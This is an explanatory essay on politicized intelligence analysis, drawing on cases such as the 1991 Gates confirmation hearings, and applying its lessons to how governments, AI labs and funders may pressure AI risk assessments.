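# Politicized analysis and its risks for AI risk assessments

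## What politicized analysis is and why AI risk assessments are exposed to it

Analysis is politicized when a policy, political or commercial preference, rather than the evidence, shapes its conclusion. The idea comes from the study of intelligence agencies, where analysts report to leaders whose policies their findings may undermine. According to Michael Warner's *Politicization and Advantage* (2019), the phrase "politicization of intelligence" began to appear in English-language books in the 1970s and spread quickly in the 1980s. Politicization was a prominent issue in the 1991 Senate hearings on Robert Gates's nomination to head the CIA.

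Politicized analysis arises wherever an assessor depends on someone with a stake in the answer, not only in intelligence work. Many of the people who now assess the dangers of AI systems depend on the companies that build them or on governments with policies to defend.

### The forms it takes

The crudest form of politicized analysis is an order to change a conclusion. Julia Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, recalls an example from Baghdad in March 2005, when she was a junior analyst. An hour before he was due to speak with the president, a general sat down at her laptop, changed minimal progress to progress, and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and she printed the result. Curlee thinks such orders are perhaps the rarest form of politicization, and Paul Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, agrees that they account for a small share of it. Pillar, who spent 28 years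 at the CIA, adds that such pressure often fails because it is so plainly improper that analysts resist.

Managers can also steer work toward a set answer without dictating what it says. Pillar gives the example of John McCone, the director of central intelligence under President Kennedy. McCone's standing had suffered because his analysts had judged that the Soviets probably would not put missiles in Cuba. A few months later, he received a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam. (An estimate is a formal judgment about something unknown or still to come, on which several agencies usually agree.) McCone sent the draft back and told the analysts to heed officials who were more hopeful about the war. They revised it, and McCone apologized after the situation in Vietnam deteriorated.

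Sometimes the preference that distorts analysis is the analysts' own. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists wrongly insisted that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville, even as contrary evidence accumulated. According to Warner, a CIA historian later interviewed the participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse.

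Analysts also censor themselves. When their unwelcome findings keep getting a bad reception, they learn to write fewer of them. Joshua Rovner, in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, calls it soft politicization when analysts tone down or withhold conclusions to avoid offending the people who use them, without being ordered to. Pherson and Pherson, in *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, suspect that self-censorship is the most widespread form of politicization, and they consider skipping a topic worse than sugarcoating it. Self-censorship needs no signal from above because, as Pillar points out, analysts can tell what their leaders want to hear as any citizen can, by listening to the leaders' public arguments.

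Leaders can also leave the analysis unchanged but quote it selectively in public. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration combined fragments of intelligence reporting to suggest an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaida. Each fragment could be accurate and the overall impression still false, and the intelligence services had no authority to correct it publicly.

### Where the definitions disagree

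Writers on the subject draw the boundary in different places. Barry Zulauf was the US intelligence community's analytic ombudsperson from 2018 to 2021, the official to whom analysts could complain that someone had slanted or suppressed their work, and he led an inquiry into intelligence on election interference. His definition has three parts:

- political appointees try, successfully or not, to change conclusions that professionals have put forward;
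- managers try, successfully or not, to get analysis that fits a predetermined conclusion or policy;
- analysts modify their own work to support or oppose a policy or party.

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a widely used textbook on intelligence, has four types, which Robert Tomes (2015), in *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, summarizes. Analysts deliberately alter assessments to support a policy; policymakers use procedures to influence what comes out; repeated negative reactions lead analysts to change later reports; policymakers cherry-pick among competing assessments. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, goes wider. For Davis, in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, an assessment is politicized if it reflects a motivated effort to distort facts and judgments for or against a policy, or if it reflects "a conspicuous, even if unmotivated, disregard for sound tradecraft standards"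 that distorts it in a similar way. (Tradecraft standards are the working rules for sound analysis, such as stating sources, assumptions, alternatives and confidence.)

A case from 2025 shows how these differ. The second Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council, the senior body that writes intelligence estimates, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. A yes would have supported the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. The council answered no. According to Curlee, who passed on the original request as a White House official, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. He refused, and Gabbard removed him.

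Under Zulauf's definition, this is politicization because the attempt is enough. Under Davis's, it is not, at least not yet, because his test applies to the written assessment, which came out as the analysts intended. Lowenthal's list doesn't settle the question, since the type that fits best concerns negative reactions and depends on what the council's remaining analysts write next. Gabbard's office, meanwhile, accused the analysts of politicization. Richard Betts (2025) reports in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that a spokesperson said Gabbard moved the council into her own headquarters to end its "weaponization and politicization". Zulauf and Davis would both call it politicization too if the analysts had slanted their work against the deportation policy, but only the evidence behind the finding can show whether they did.

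Official inquiries into Iraq differed in a similar way. Tomes recounts that a 2004 Senate report found no specific case of analysts being pressured to change their reporting on Iraqi weapons. In 2008 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, presenting a later report, accused the administration of presenting unsubstantiated or contradicted intelligence as fact. Both can be right, because the 2004 finding concerned pressure on analysts, while Rockefeller's accusation concerned how the administration used intelligence in public.

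Davis's clause about unmotivated carelessness has practical appeal because a reader can see sloppy work but not motives. However, it merges two faults that need different remedies, since better training helps a careless analyst but not one whose boss wants a particular answer. Warner also warns that very broad definitions tempt partisans to use the charge of politicization to attack policies they dislike.

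### What falls outside

Honest error is the easiest to distinguish from politicization. Analysts work with missing and ambiguous information, and some of their best-argued judgments turn out wrong. Cognitive bias is harder to distinguish. Tomes separates politicization from habits such as anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first piece of information) and groupthink on the ground that these are largely unconscious, but Pillar thinks many politicized adjustments are unconscious too. A better test is whether the error would have gone the other way if the people in charge had wanted the opposite conclusion. An anchored analyst would make the same mistake under any boss. Pillar concedes that hardly anyone can prove what would have happened, which is why so few cases are beyond dispute.

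Editing is legitimate too, even when analysts dislike it. Davis allows policymakers to change the question, ask for a second look at the evidence and request alternative readings. A manager who tightens standards on a sensitive draft is doing the job, and Davis warns analysts against alleging politicization whenever they lose control of a paper's conclusions. But Pillar notes that managers who fear a leader's anger question unwelcome drafts harder than welcome ones. Each round of questions looks like ordinary rigor, so detecting the slant requires comparing how different drafts were treated. The choice of questions can also slant analysis. If a leader repeatedly asks for links between Iraq and al-Qaida, even honest answers will add up to a large file, and its size will mislead readers about the strength of the evidence.

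A leader who reads an assessment and then disregards it has not politicized it. When Gabbard gave an analysis that conflicted with President Trump's claim that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon, he replied, "I don't care what she said." That may be unwise, but it did not change the analysis. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, calls this neglect. He also classifies cherry-picking as neglect, while Lowenthal considers it politicization.

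### Betts and Rovner on whether some of it is useful

Betts (2003) argues in *Politicization of Intelligence* that politicization is to some degree inevitable and in some forms necessary. He takes the word literally, to mean bringing something into the realm of politics. Analysis that no decision-maker reads is useless, and decision-makers have little time, so somebody has to choose the questions they face, deliver the answer before they decide, and present it in a form that holds their attention. Betts counts a manager's editing for that purpose as benign politicization. He also holds, without exception, that policy preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments".

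The difficult cases lie between packaging and pandering. Betts asks about an analyst who decides "simply not to poke a policymaker in the eye", softening the presentation of a negative view because a blunt version would only provoke anger and rejection. Advisers deal with the same leaders repeatedly, and one who uses up his influence on one argument may be left out of the next, which could matter more.

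Rovner took up this case in an article titled "Is Politicization Ever a Good Thing?" and again in his essay on the Iran deal. In the essay, he objects that softening does not achieve what it is meant to achieve. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted support for a missile-defense system and pressed Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, to exaggerate a new Soviet missile. Helms brought the published estimates into line, and later said that the agency would otherwise have suffered permanent damage. The White House increasingly shut the agency out anyway, and Nixon fired Helms in 1972. George Tenet, who held the same post before the Iraq war, declassified intelligence that supported the president's case although he knew of his analysts' doubts. When no weapons were found, the administration blamed the agency.

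Two directors who fared badly are weak evidence for a general rule. Nobody knows whether either would have done better by being blunt, and the acting chair in the Tren de Aragua case was blunt and lost his post. Still, the cases weaken the argument for the bargain Betts describes. Softening always gives the reader a weaker warning than the evidence supports, and it may not bring the intended access.

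Pillar's work brings out another problem with Betts's norm, which protects the judgment but lets analysts choose how to present it. Readers take their message from the presentation, and "true, with three exceptions" and "false, with three exceptions" can describe the same finding. During the Vietnam War, the military command wanted the count of enemy troops to stay below a certain figure. The CIA's negotiators agreed to an estimate that left some militias out of the total by definition and put the fuller picture in footnotes and back pages. They could tell themselves that they had abandoned nothing. Packaging is defensible when it helps a leader grasp an unwelcome finding, but it is soft politicization when it lets him miss the finding, even if the back pages include it.

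### AI risk assessments and what exposes them

An AI risk assessment is a judgment about the likelihood and severity of harm from a particular AI system or from AI in general. Companies publish risk reports on their own models, and government bodies test models too. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the company, test its models or review its safety claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes them from second-party contractors, who have commercial ties to the developer. Expert panels weigh the published research, as in the International AI Safety Report. Forecasters estimate the probability or date of events such as an AI-caused catastrophe.

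All of these rest on ambiguous evidence, which leaves room for preferences to influence the conclusions. Pillar gives the example of a night in August 1964 when US analysts had to decide from murky intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. A government historian later called it an "analytic coin toss". The analysts knew which answer the administration wanted, gave it, and were probably wrong. AI assessors make many similarly uncertain judgments, because a test shows what a model did under test conditions and they must judge what it would do elsewhere. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the methods as still maturing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is little consensus on protocols,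 scope or how to disclose results. Without standard procedures, it is hard to notice when an assessor has chosen a method because it favors a convenient answer.

Past outcomes do little to correct slanted AI risk assessments. A weather forecaster who slants her forecasts will have a visibly bad record within months. But if an assessor puts a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1% when the right figure is 20%, there will still be no catastrophe four times out of five.

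Few other evaluators can contradict a slanted assessment, because serious testing takes computing power and deep access to the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) find in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the companies under evaluation, or institutions in a few rich countries, control most of what such testing requires. In the three published joint exercises of the international network of government AI safety institutes, the lead institutes also ran the models.

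Existing assessors often depend on the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluators typically get access when a company opts in or pays, and that the leading companies largely control what evaluators test and what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and there have already been tensions over publishing the findings. Adan and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on researchers who use industry resources to avoid findings that might lose them future access. This is soft politicization, with a company in the role of the leader. Personal financial interests can create similar pressure, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many experts in the field hold equity in the companies. Government testers can face pressure from their superiors in government. According to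 an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US center for AI safety are informally reporting to a White House office, although the center is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department.

### What a pressured report is worth

Exposure to pressure changes how much a reader should learn from a reassuring report, even though it does not show that anyone gave way. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the rough size of the effect.

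Suppose that before any assessment the chance that a system is high-risk is 30%. An independent assessor reports "low" for 95% of low-risk systems and, by mistake, for 20% of high-risk ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is high-risk after a "low" report:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.725 ≈ 8%

Now suppose that pressure raises the 20% to 70% and changes nothing else:

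(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.21 / 0.875 = 24%

A "low" rating from the independent assessor reduces the probability that a system is dangerous from 30% to about 8%. The same rating from the pressured assessor reduces it only to 24%, even if the two reports are worded identically. Among 1,000 such systems, the independent assessor would rate 60 dangerous ones "low", and the pressured assessor would rate 210 that way. But the pressured assessor would be right about 665 of the 700 safe systems, so a reader who checked only those would notice nothing wrong.

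A "high" report keeps more of its value when the assessor is under pressure, because the pressure is to avoid that answer. It raises the probability of high risk from 30% to 87% if the assessor is independent, and to 72% if the assessor is under pressure.

Most readers cannot tell whether an assessor is independent or under pressure. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely should put the risk at about 17% after reading a "low" report, roughly double what they should conclude if they knew the assessor was independent.

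## Judging a charge of slanted analysis in the 1991 Gates hearings

Robert Gates joined the CIA as an analyst in 1966. In January 1982 William Casey, President Reagan's CIA director, put him in charge of the agency's analytic branch. From 1983 Gates also chaired the National Intelligence Council, so he oversaw both the CIA's own papers and the interagency estimates. He became Casey's deputy in April 1986. When President George H. W. Bush nominated him to run the agency in 1991, some people who had worked under him objected. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Some in Agency Oppose Gates as CIA Chief* that serving officers were taking their complaints to Congress. They alleged that he had slanted analysis of the Soviet Union to suit Casey and the White House.

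According to the National Security Archive, the hearings that followed were the most detailed examination of US intelligence practices since the congressional investigations of the 1970s. They are useful because both sides testified under oath about the same documents.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991) reduced the charge to three questions: whether Gates had ordered changes to analysis to back a political view that the intelligence did not support, whether he had withheld papers or manipulated their circulation to reduce their effect, and whether he had intimidated analysts into silence. The committee's staff interviewed about 80 analysts and reviewed several hundred documents.

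Six witnesses testified in public, three on each side. Melvin Goodman, a former division chief in the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, was the main accuser. Jennifer Glaudemans, a former analyst in that office, and Harold Ford, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, supported him. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the Soviet office, and Lawrence Gershwin, who oversaw estimates on strategic weapons, defended Gates. So did Graham Fuller, who had overseen estimates on the Near East and written the most disputed passage in the affair.

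### The paper on the attempt to kill the Pope

Mehmet Ali Agca shot Pope John Paul II in May 1981. CIA analysts doubted that Moscow was responsible, and a 1983 study concluded that it was not. But in 1984 the agency's operations branch, which runs its spies, began to receive reports that the Soviet military was behind the attack. At a meeting in 1985, Casey said he believed the Soviets had done it. According to MacEachin, Gates suggested that analysts gather all the agency's material on the shooting, including circumstantial material, and see how strong a case it would make against Moscow.

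The two Soviet specialists who contributed to the paper understood that they were to build the best case they could. MacEachin remembered helping to write a preface telling readers this, but the finished paper had none. It went to the president with a cover note, signed by Gates, that described it as the CIA's "first comprehensive examination" of who was behind the attack. The note said that questions remained but that the agency could present its findings "with some confidence".

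Goodman charged that Gates had ordered the paper in secret and forbidden any look at contrary evidence. He also accused Gates of rewriting the key judgments (the summary at the front), deleting the preface, and using the cover note to pass off his own view as the agency's. Lance Haus, the manager who supervised the work, swore that he had drafted the key judgments and the cover note himself and had cut the preface after consulting Kay Oliver, a co-author. Elizabeth Seeger, the principal author, swore that Gates never told her what to conclude and that he refused another official's request for a title that more strongly implicated the Kremlin. Goodman had not worked on the paper, so the first-hand accounts are better evidence than his of who did what.

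The paper was still defective. MacEachin had a colleague, John Hibbits, write a critique, but the paper had gone out before he forwarded the critique to Gates. Gates then commissioned a review of all the agency's work on the shooting. The reviewers faulted the 1983 study too, but they found that the 1985 paper handled alternative explanations poorly and gave too little warning about the reliability of its sources. Apart from its two main authors, they found nobody at the working level, in either the analytic or the operations branch, who agreed with its overall argument. They thought the leadership might not have directed the conclusion, but that the staff's belief that the leadership was biased may have skewed it. Oliver maintained that the paper weighed the case for Soviet involvement rather than simply making it, though she granted that it perhaps should have had a preface.

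Gates told the senators that the cover note probably should have warned readers about the missing alternatives. When asked why he had not alerted readers after the review, he cited the note's line about remaining questions. Goodman's specific accusations mostly fail, but a weaker charge holds up. The director's opinion was known, the assignment asked for one side of the argument, and a manager removed the label that would have made this clear. The paper could therefore come out slanted without anyone ordering that result. Gates had proposed the assignment and signed the note, so he shares responsibility for a paper that gave the president more confidence than the agency's specialists had.

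### The May 1985 estimate on Iran

In the Iran case, the Soviet office had long held that Moscow had little chance of gaining influence in Iran while Ayatollah Khomeini lived. Fuller thought the regime might collapse. On May 7, 1985, he wrote a memorandum suggesting that the United States reconsider its policy of blocking arms sales to Iran. A week later the president's national security adviser asked the CIA to update its estimate on Iran. On May 17 Fuller wrote again, urging that allies be free to sell Iran arms to offset Soviet inroads. Fuller, who was in charge of the estimate, was therefore recommending a policy that depended on one of its conclusions.

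The Soviet office drafted the passage on Moscow's prospects and judged that Moscow was unlikely to make inroads. Fuller rewrote it to say that the climate favored Soviet inroads. He showed both versions to Gates, who preferred Fuller's. When the Soviet analysts objected at the drafting meeting, Fuller told them that Gates had approved the new text, and they backed down. Glaudemans explained that an appeal would have gone to Gates, who had already taken a side, and that her office had lost many such fights. MacEachin, who could have appealed on their behalf, testified that he did not know what had happened.

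The State Department then objected that the estimate exaggerated the instability inside Iran. Casey told its representative to take a footnote, the usual way to record a minority judgment in the estimate itself. Several days later Gates telephoned the head of State's intelligence bureau and persuaded him to drop the footnote. In March 1987 Gates wrote to the committee that there had been "no dissents to the Estimate from any agency", which was literally true, but only because of his call.

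Gates replied that the footnote was trivial and concerned Iranian politics, not the Soviet passage. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described State's objection in the same way, so the footnote was not a suppressed dissent about Soviet influence. That disagreement had arisen earlier, inside the CIA, and was never recorded in a footnote. Gates also testified that Fuller had used his name without permission. Fuller admitted this, called his conduct "a form of hardball" and apologized, but he defended the text. He argued that if the regime fell while the West refused to sell it arms, Moscow was the natural supplier, and that an estimate should warn of such dangers even when evidence is scarce.

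That is a reasonable argument for writing a warning. Ford answered that Gates and Fuller had written a worst-case paper without identifying it as one. Readers could not tell that the CIA's own Soviet specialists thought the danger remote. A new estimate in February 1986 reversed the judgment, and Gates conceded in 1991 that the 1985 version had been a sharp departure and turned out wrong. Richard Kerr, the acting director, thought the 1985 estimate was bad but not slanted. He blamed the practice of letting one officer draft an estimate and then chair the meeting that criticizes it.

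Kerr's explanation does not cover what happened in January 1987, when Glaudemans helped prepare Gates's testimony on Iran for another Senate committee. In her draft, she told him that the Soviet office had disagreed with the 1985 estimate, which differed markedly from the CIA's other work. According to Glaudemans, Gates left this out and described much the same Soviet threat as the estimate had, although the agencies had dropped that view almost a year before. Gates said in 1991 that including her note would have meant "rehashing a bureaucratic battle" that her office had lost. But by the time he testified, further analysis had vindicated her office, and the senators had asked for the intelligence behind the administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Gates told them that the Soviet threat had been one of the motives for those sales. In 1991 he said that the main motive was to free American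 hostages.

### The other charges and the missing evidence

Gates answered Goodman in 20 numbered points, and the committee examined 11 further allegations. Some of the charges did not hold up. Goodman admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge of Gates's part in claims about Soviet chemical weapons. He also said that Gates had replaced an analyst who would not link drug dealers to terrorists, but the CIA papers the committee obtained consistently found no strong link. Other charges were one person's word against another's. Wayne Limberg, a former branch chief, swore that in March 1986 Gates ordered an urgent study to confirm Casey's sense that Soviet aid to the Third World was rising. Limberg said that when the figures did not support this, Gates glanced at the report and threw it aside. Gates did not remember the meetings and disputed the account. In several other cases, the CIA could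 not find the draft in question.

Gates's defenders pointed to unwelcome work that he had allowed through. During Reagan's military buildup, and against the Pentagon's wishes, he backed a 1983 judgment that Soviet military spending had leveled off. Senator Frank Murkowski, the committee's vice chairman, noted that nearly 2,500 major assessments had crossed Gates's desk and that critics seriously disputed fewer than ten. That low rate is evidence against a claim that he slanted everything, but weaker evidence against the claim that he slanted what Casey cared about most. The total also leaves out papers that nobody dared to write.

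The defenders also explained the quarrels differently, as the result of Gates correcting a bias. Fuller thought the Soviet office took too benign a view of Moscow. MacEachin recalled that analysts had seen the military preparations for the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979 but had forecast neither, because they thought it would be foolish for the Soviets to invade. A manager had good grounds for pushing such an office to consider darker possibilities. Glaudemans replied that phrases like "soft on the Soviets" silenced people in an agency that gave its staff polygraph tests about their loyalty.

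Gates's best official evidence came from the CIA's inspector general, whose staff examined the Soviet office in 1988. They reported a widespread perception that its judgments had been shaped to support administration policy, but "found no convincing evidence to support this charge." Gates said that when he asked analysts whether anyone had distorted their own work, they nearly always said no but had heard that it happened in the next branch over, which is the pattern a rumor would produce.

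The inspectors' finding is also consistent with self-censorship, because an analyst who drops an idea leaves no altered draft to find. The same inspectors warned that analysts who believed there was a party line might "submerge their own views" to suit it. Glaudemans compared politicization to fog, which is real although nobody can hold it. Limberg remembered having to persuade analysts to write papers because they were sure Gates would never let them out. Kerr objected that a charge needs evidence of deliberate changes, which "fog" does not provide. MacEachin added that an official accused in this way can never clear his name. Both have a point, but sworn accounts from people who watched colleagues hold back are evidence too. The inspectors' finding is reassuring about the papers the office published but is weak evidence about those it never produced.

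### The verdict and Gates's remedies

The committee summarized the evidence on each charge of slanting but gave no collective verdict. On October 18, 1991, it voted 11 to 4 to recommend Gates. Its chairman, David Boren, wrote that the documents did not support "blanket politicization", though he thought Gates had lacked leadership and sensitivity. Ernest Hollings, who opposed the nomination, granted that people may disagree about whether an analysis has been skewed or sharpened, but he found the pattern repeated across so many estimates that it amounted to a policy. The full Senate confirmed Gates on November 5 by 64 votes to 31. Goodman told Democracy Now! (2006) that Gates had drawn more opposition than all previous CIA directors combined.

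The senators were choosing a director, so neither vote cleared Gates of the charge that he had slanted analysis. Boren backed Gates partly because of his experience, his closeness to the president and his support for congressional oversight.

Gates had offered the committee eight remedies. He would make the analysts' professional ethic part of daily work, judge managers by it, and teach it in training courses. The inspector general would monitor the analytic process and hear complaints. Gates would also encourage Congress to revive its subcommittees on analysis, ask the president's intelligence advisory board for help, consider a council of retired officers, and ask the analysts for their own ideas. Four of the remedies would involve people outside the analysts' chain of command, but none would give an analyst the right to print a dissent.

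In *Guarding Against Politicization*, a speech to CIA staff on March 16, 1992, Gates (1992) said that even the perception of a tainted search for truth "deeply troubles us". He still thought some of the complaints were mistaken. In a message from the same year, quoted by Pherson and Pherson, he wrote of "unwarranted concerns about politicization".

### Five tests for a charge of slanting

**Did the conclusion change without new evidence?** A reviewer can check this by comparing successive versions and listing what the analysts learned in between. The Iran estimate does badly on this test, because Gates could cite a visit to Moscow by an Iranian deputy foreign minister and a few other friendly signals, which is thin support for reversing a settled view. The Pope paper does better, since new reports had come in, though Goodman called them second- and third-hand. A change without new evidence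 does not prove bad faith, because a fresh reader may see something that specialists have missed. The test also can't detect a conclusion that should have changed but didn't. *The Evil Abstraction*, in The Nation, quotes MacEachin as saying that for decades the CIA had "approached the Soviet Union as a kind of abstraction" and so was unprepared for what happened there.

**Who changed it, and did they record a reason?** Written records helped Gates at least once. Glaudemans had heard that Gates rejected a paper on sanctions against Libya because it contradicted US policy. The committee found a 1983 draft with his notes in the margins, many of them requests for sources and evidence, and a memorandum in which he called the author biased and said that other reviewers agreed. Records like these make a charge much easier to check. But the stated reason may still be a pretext, and written records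 can leave out pressure that people apply in conversation, as Fuller did when he invoked Gates's name at the drafting meeting.

**Did the assessment include the dissent?** Several analysts said that Gates barred them from adding footnotes to estimates. He answered that his branch had taken at least sixteen between 1983 and 1986. That disproves a total ban, but the committee found that twelve of the footnotes dealt with Soviet military or technical matters. The only ones on political questions concerned other countries, and all of them argued that the threat to the United States was greater than the main text suggested. None fell within the accusers' field. A reviewer should therefore count an assessor's printed dissents and also sort them by subject and by whether they rate the risk higher or lower than the main text. A missing footnote may still only mean that everyone agreed, or that the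 dissenter gave it up in exchange for better wording. Limberg said he used to threaten footnotes to win such changes, and that he lost this leverage in 1984 when Gates told him to take none. Gates denied having such a policy.

**Did welcome and unwelcome drafts face the same standard?** In December 1984 Goodman wrote a memorandum predicting that the Soviets would not send MiG fighters to Nicaragua for the time being. Gates leaned toward the same view but stopped the memorandum because he saw no sense in making a prediction "when we really don't have anything to go on". Five months later he preferred Fuller's speculative passage on Iran. Goodman complained that analysts could guess when the guess made Moscow look dangerous but not when it made Moscow look cautious. Each decision is defensible on its own, and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had published a similar forecast about the MiGs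 a week before Goodman sent his. Two cases picked after the fact are also weak evidence of a double standard. A proper test would compare reviewers' comments on a large sample of welcome and unwelcome drafts, but the committee collected documents on papers that someone had complained about.

**Did people stop writing?** Carolyn Ekedahl, another analyst in the Soviet office, was asked in the mid-1980s to write a paper on Soviet activity in the Third World. She asked her manager to check that the head of the office wanted it, because she expected senior officials to reject anything analytical she wrote on the subject. He checked, she wrote the draft, and new managers cancelled it in 1985. She left the office soon afterwards. Limberg said that output fell and that analysts turned to long-term research because it was "safer". Abandoned drafts, dropped topics and departures can reveal self-censorship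 that an investigator would miss by only comparing texts. But the Soviet office also went through repeated reorganizations, which can reduce output even when no one is slanting the analysis, and some analysts may have wrongly expected a boss to reject work they never submitted. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator has to interview the people who left as well as those who stayed.

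## Finding the pressure on an AI risk assessment from governments, labs and funders

Readers of an AI risk assessment can seldom compare drafts or question analysts under oath, as the senators who examined Robert Gates could. They can usually find out who was in a position to pressure the assessors and which answer that party would have liked, but this establishes only a motive and an opportunity. Showing that a conclusion changed requires an earlier draft or a person who saw it change.

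### The White House and the US testing center

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, and critics worry that someone there could alter or mute their findings in deference to the technology industry. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the arrangement, asking for anonymity to protect people still at the center, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

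Two unnamed people who have left the government would be thin support on their own, but officials in the administration gave a similar account. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information, a White House official said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the center. These sources are also unnamed, but the White House official was defending the move, saying that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need for it. The reporting line is therefore fairly well established, though its effect on the center's findings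 is not.

Pressure on an assessment is most likely to favor reassuring findings. President Trump has taken an outwardly hands-off approach to AI safety, and in September 2026 he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A finding that a leading American model is dangerous would embarrass his administration. But the same government can also want an alarming finding. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and the government reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that both steps rested on executive discretion rather than a process set out in law. An official who had to defend such an order would have welcomed an alarming test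 result. A reader therefore needs to know what the government was trying to do at the time of an assessment, as well as its general attitude to AI.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. Federal car-safety researchers, by contrast, share their crash-test data with the public. For an outside reader, the lack of published results is a bigger problem than the reporting line. The first test drawn from the Gates hearings is whether a conclusion changed without new evidence. Readers can't apply it without at least two versions of a conclusion, and here they may have none. If staff are holding results back to avoid annoying the White House, that is soft politicization, but a shortage of people or a wish to keep dangerous details private would also leave the results unpublished.

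The center is in a weak position to resist pressure. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The firing could have had many causes, but staff who have seen two directors leave in one year may hesitate to fight over a draft.

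Some people see the move as a gain because closeness to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is Betts's point about analysis that nobody reads, and it is somewhat persuasive for a very small office with a budget of $10 million a year. But an office that owes its influence to the president's goodwill has more to lose by displeasing him.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed to a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers. The critics are worried about what could happen, and have not named a finding that the White House changed.

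### Companies that write the reports and control the access

An AI company can influence what the public learns about its models by writing its own risk reports and deciding who else may test the models. The company will usually prefer reassuring results, because a finding of high risk can delay a release or invite regulation.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to notice if managers softened a report, so his departure deserves more weight than an outsider's complaint. However, his criticism of the culture does not show that anyone altered a finding. Anyone alleging that would have to identify the report,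 the original wording and the person who changed it. OpenAI's reply does not settle whether findings were altered either, since it concerns controls and pace, not who edits the reports.

Even when the company gives outsiders access, they may see only a model's inputs and outputs, which Adan and colleagues consider too little for many rigorous audits. Researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. Adan and colleagues define independence as requiring the freedom to choose methods and publish findings, the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to continue the work.

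An evaluator can be free to write anything but unable to run the model, and so has to comment on results that someone else produced. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and co-authored the resulting report. Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan researchers ran a model themselves, though they may have been able to.

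Some assessments that no company commissioned also rely on company evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, warned in its preliminary report, published in July 2026, that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including benchmark scores and forecasts of how fast AI agents are improving. The direction of the slant is harder to guess here, because high benchmark scores can frighten readers as well as attract customers. A panel that relies on them could overstate both the promise and the danger of AI.

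Companies do not always act as though they want to escape scrutiny. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to do that, though it might prefer a small, voluntary tester to a strict regulator.

### Who pays for the UN panel, and who sits on it

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) accused the UN's "supposedly independent" panel of having close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

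The UN's documents establish the rules for its AI panel, but they can't settle whether the panel has been pressured. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires every candidate to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so after appointment. It also encourages companies, foundations and other donors to support the panel with voluntary contributions, on condition that these are made public.

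The panel's report lists four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report doesn't state how much each funder gave or on what conditions, and that it includes no declarations of panel members' interests. Readers would need those declarations to check Ahmed's charge.

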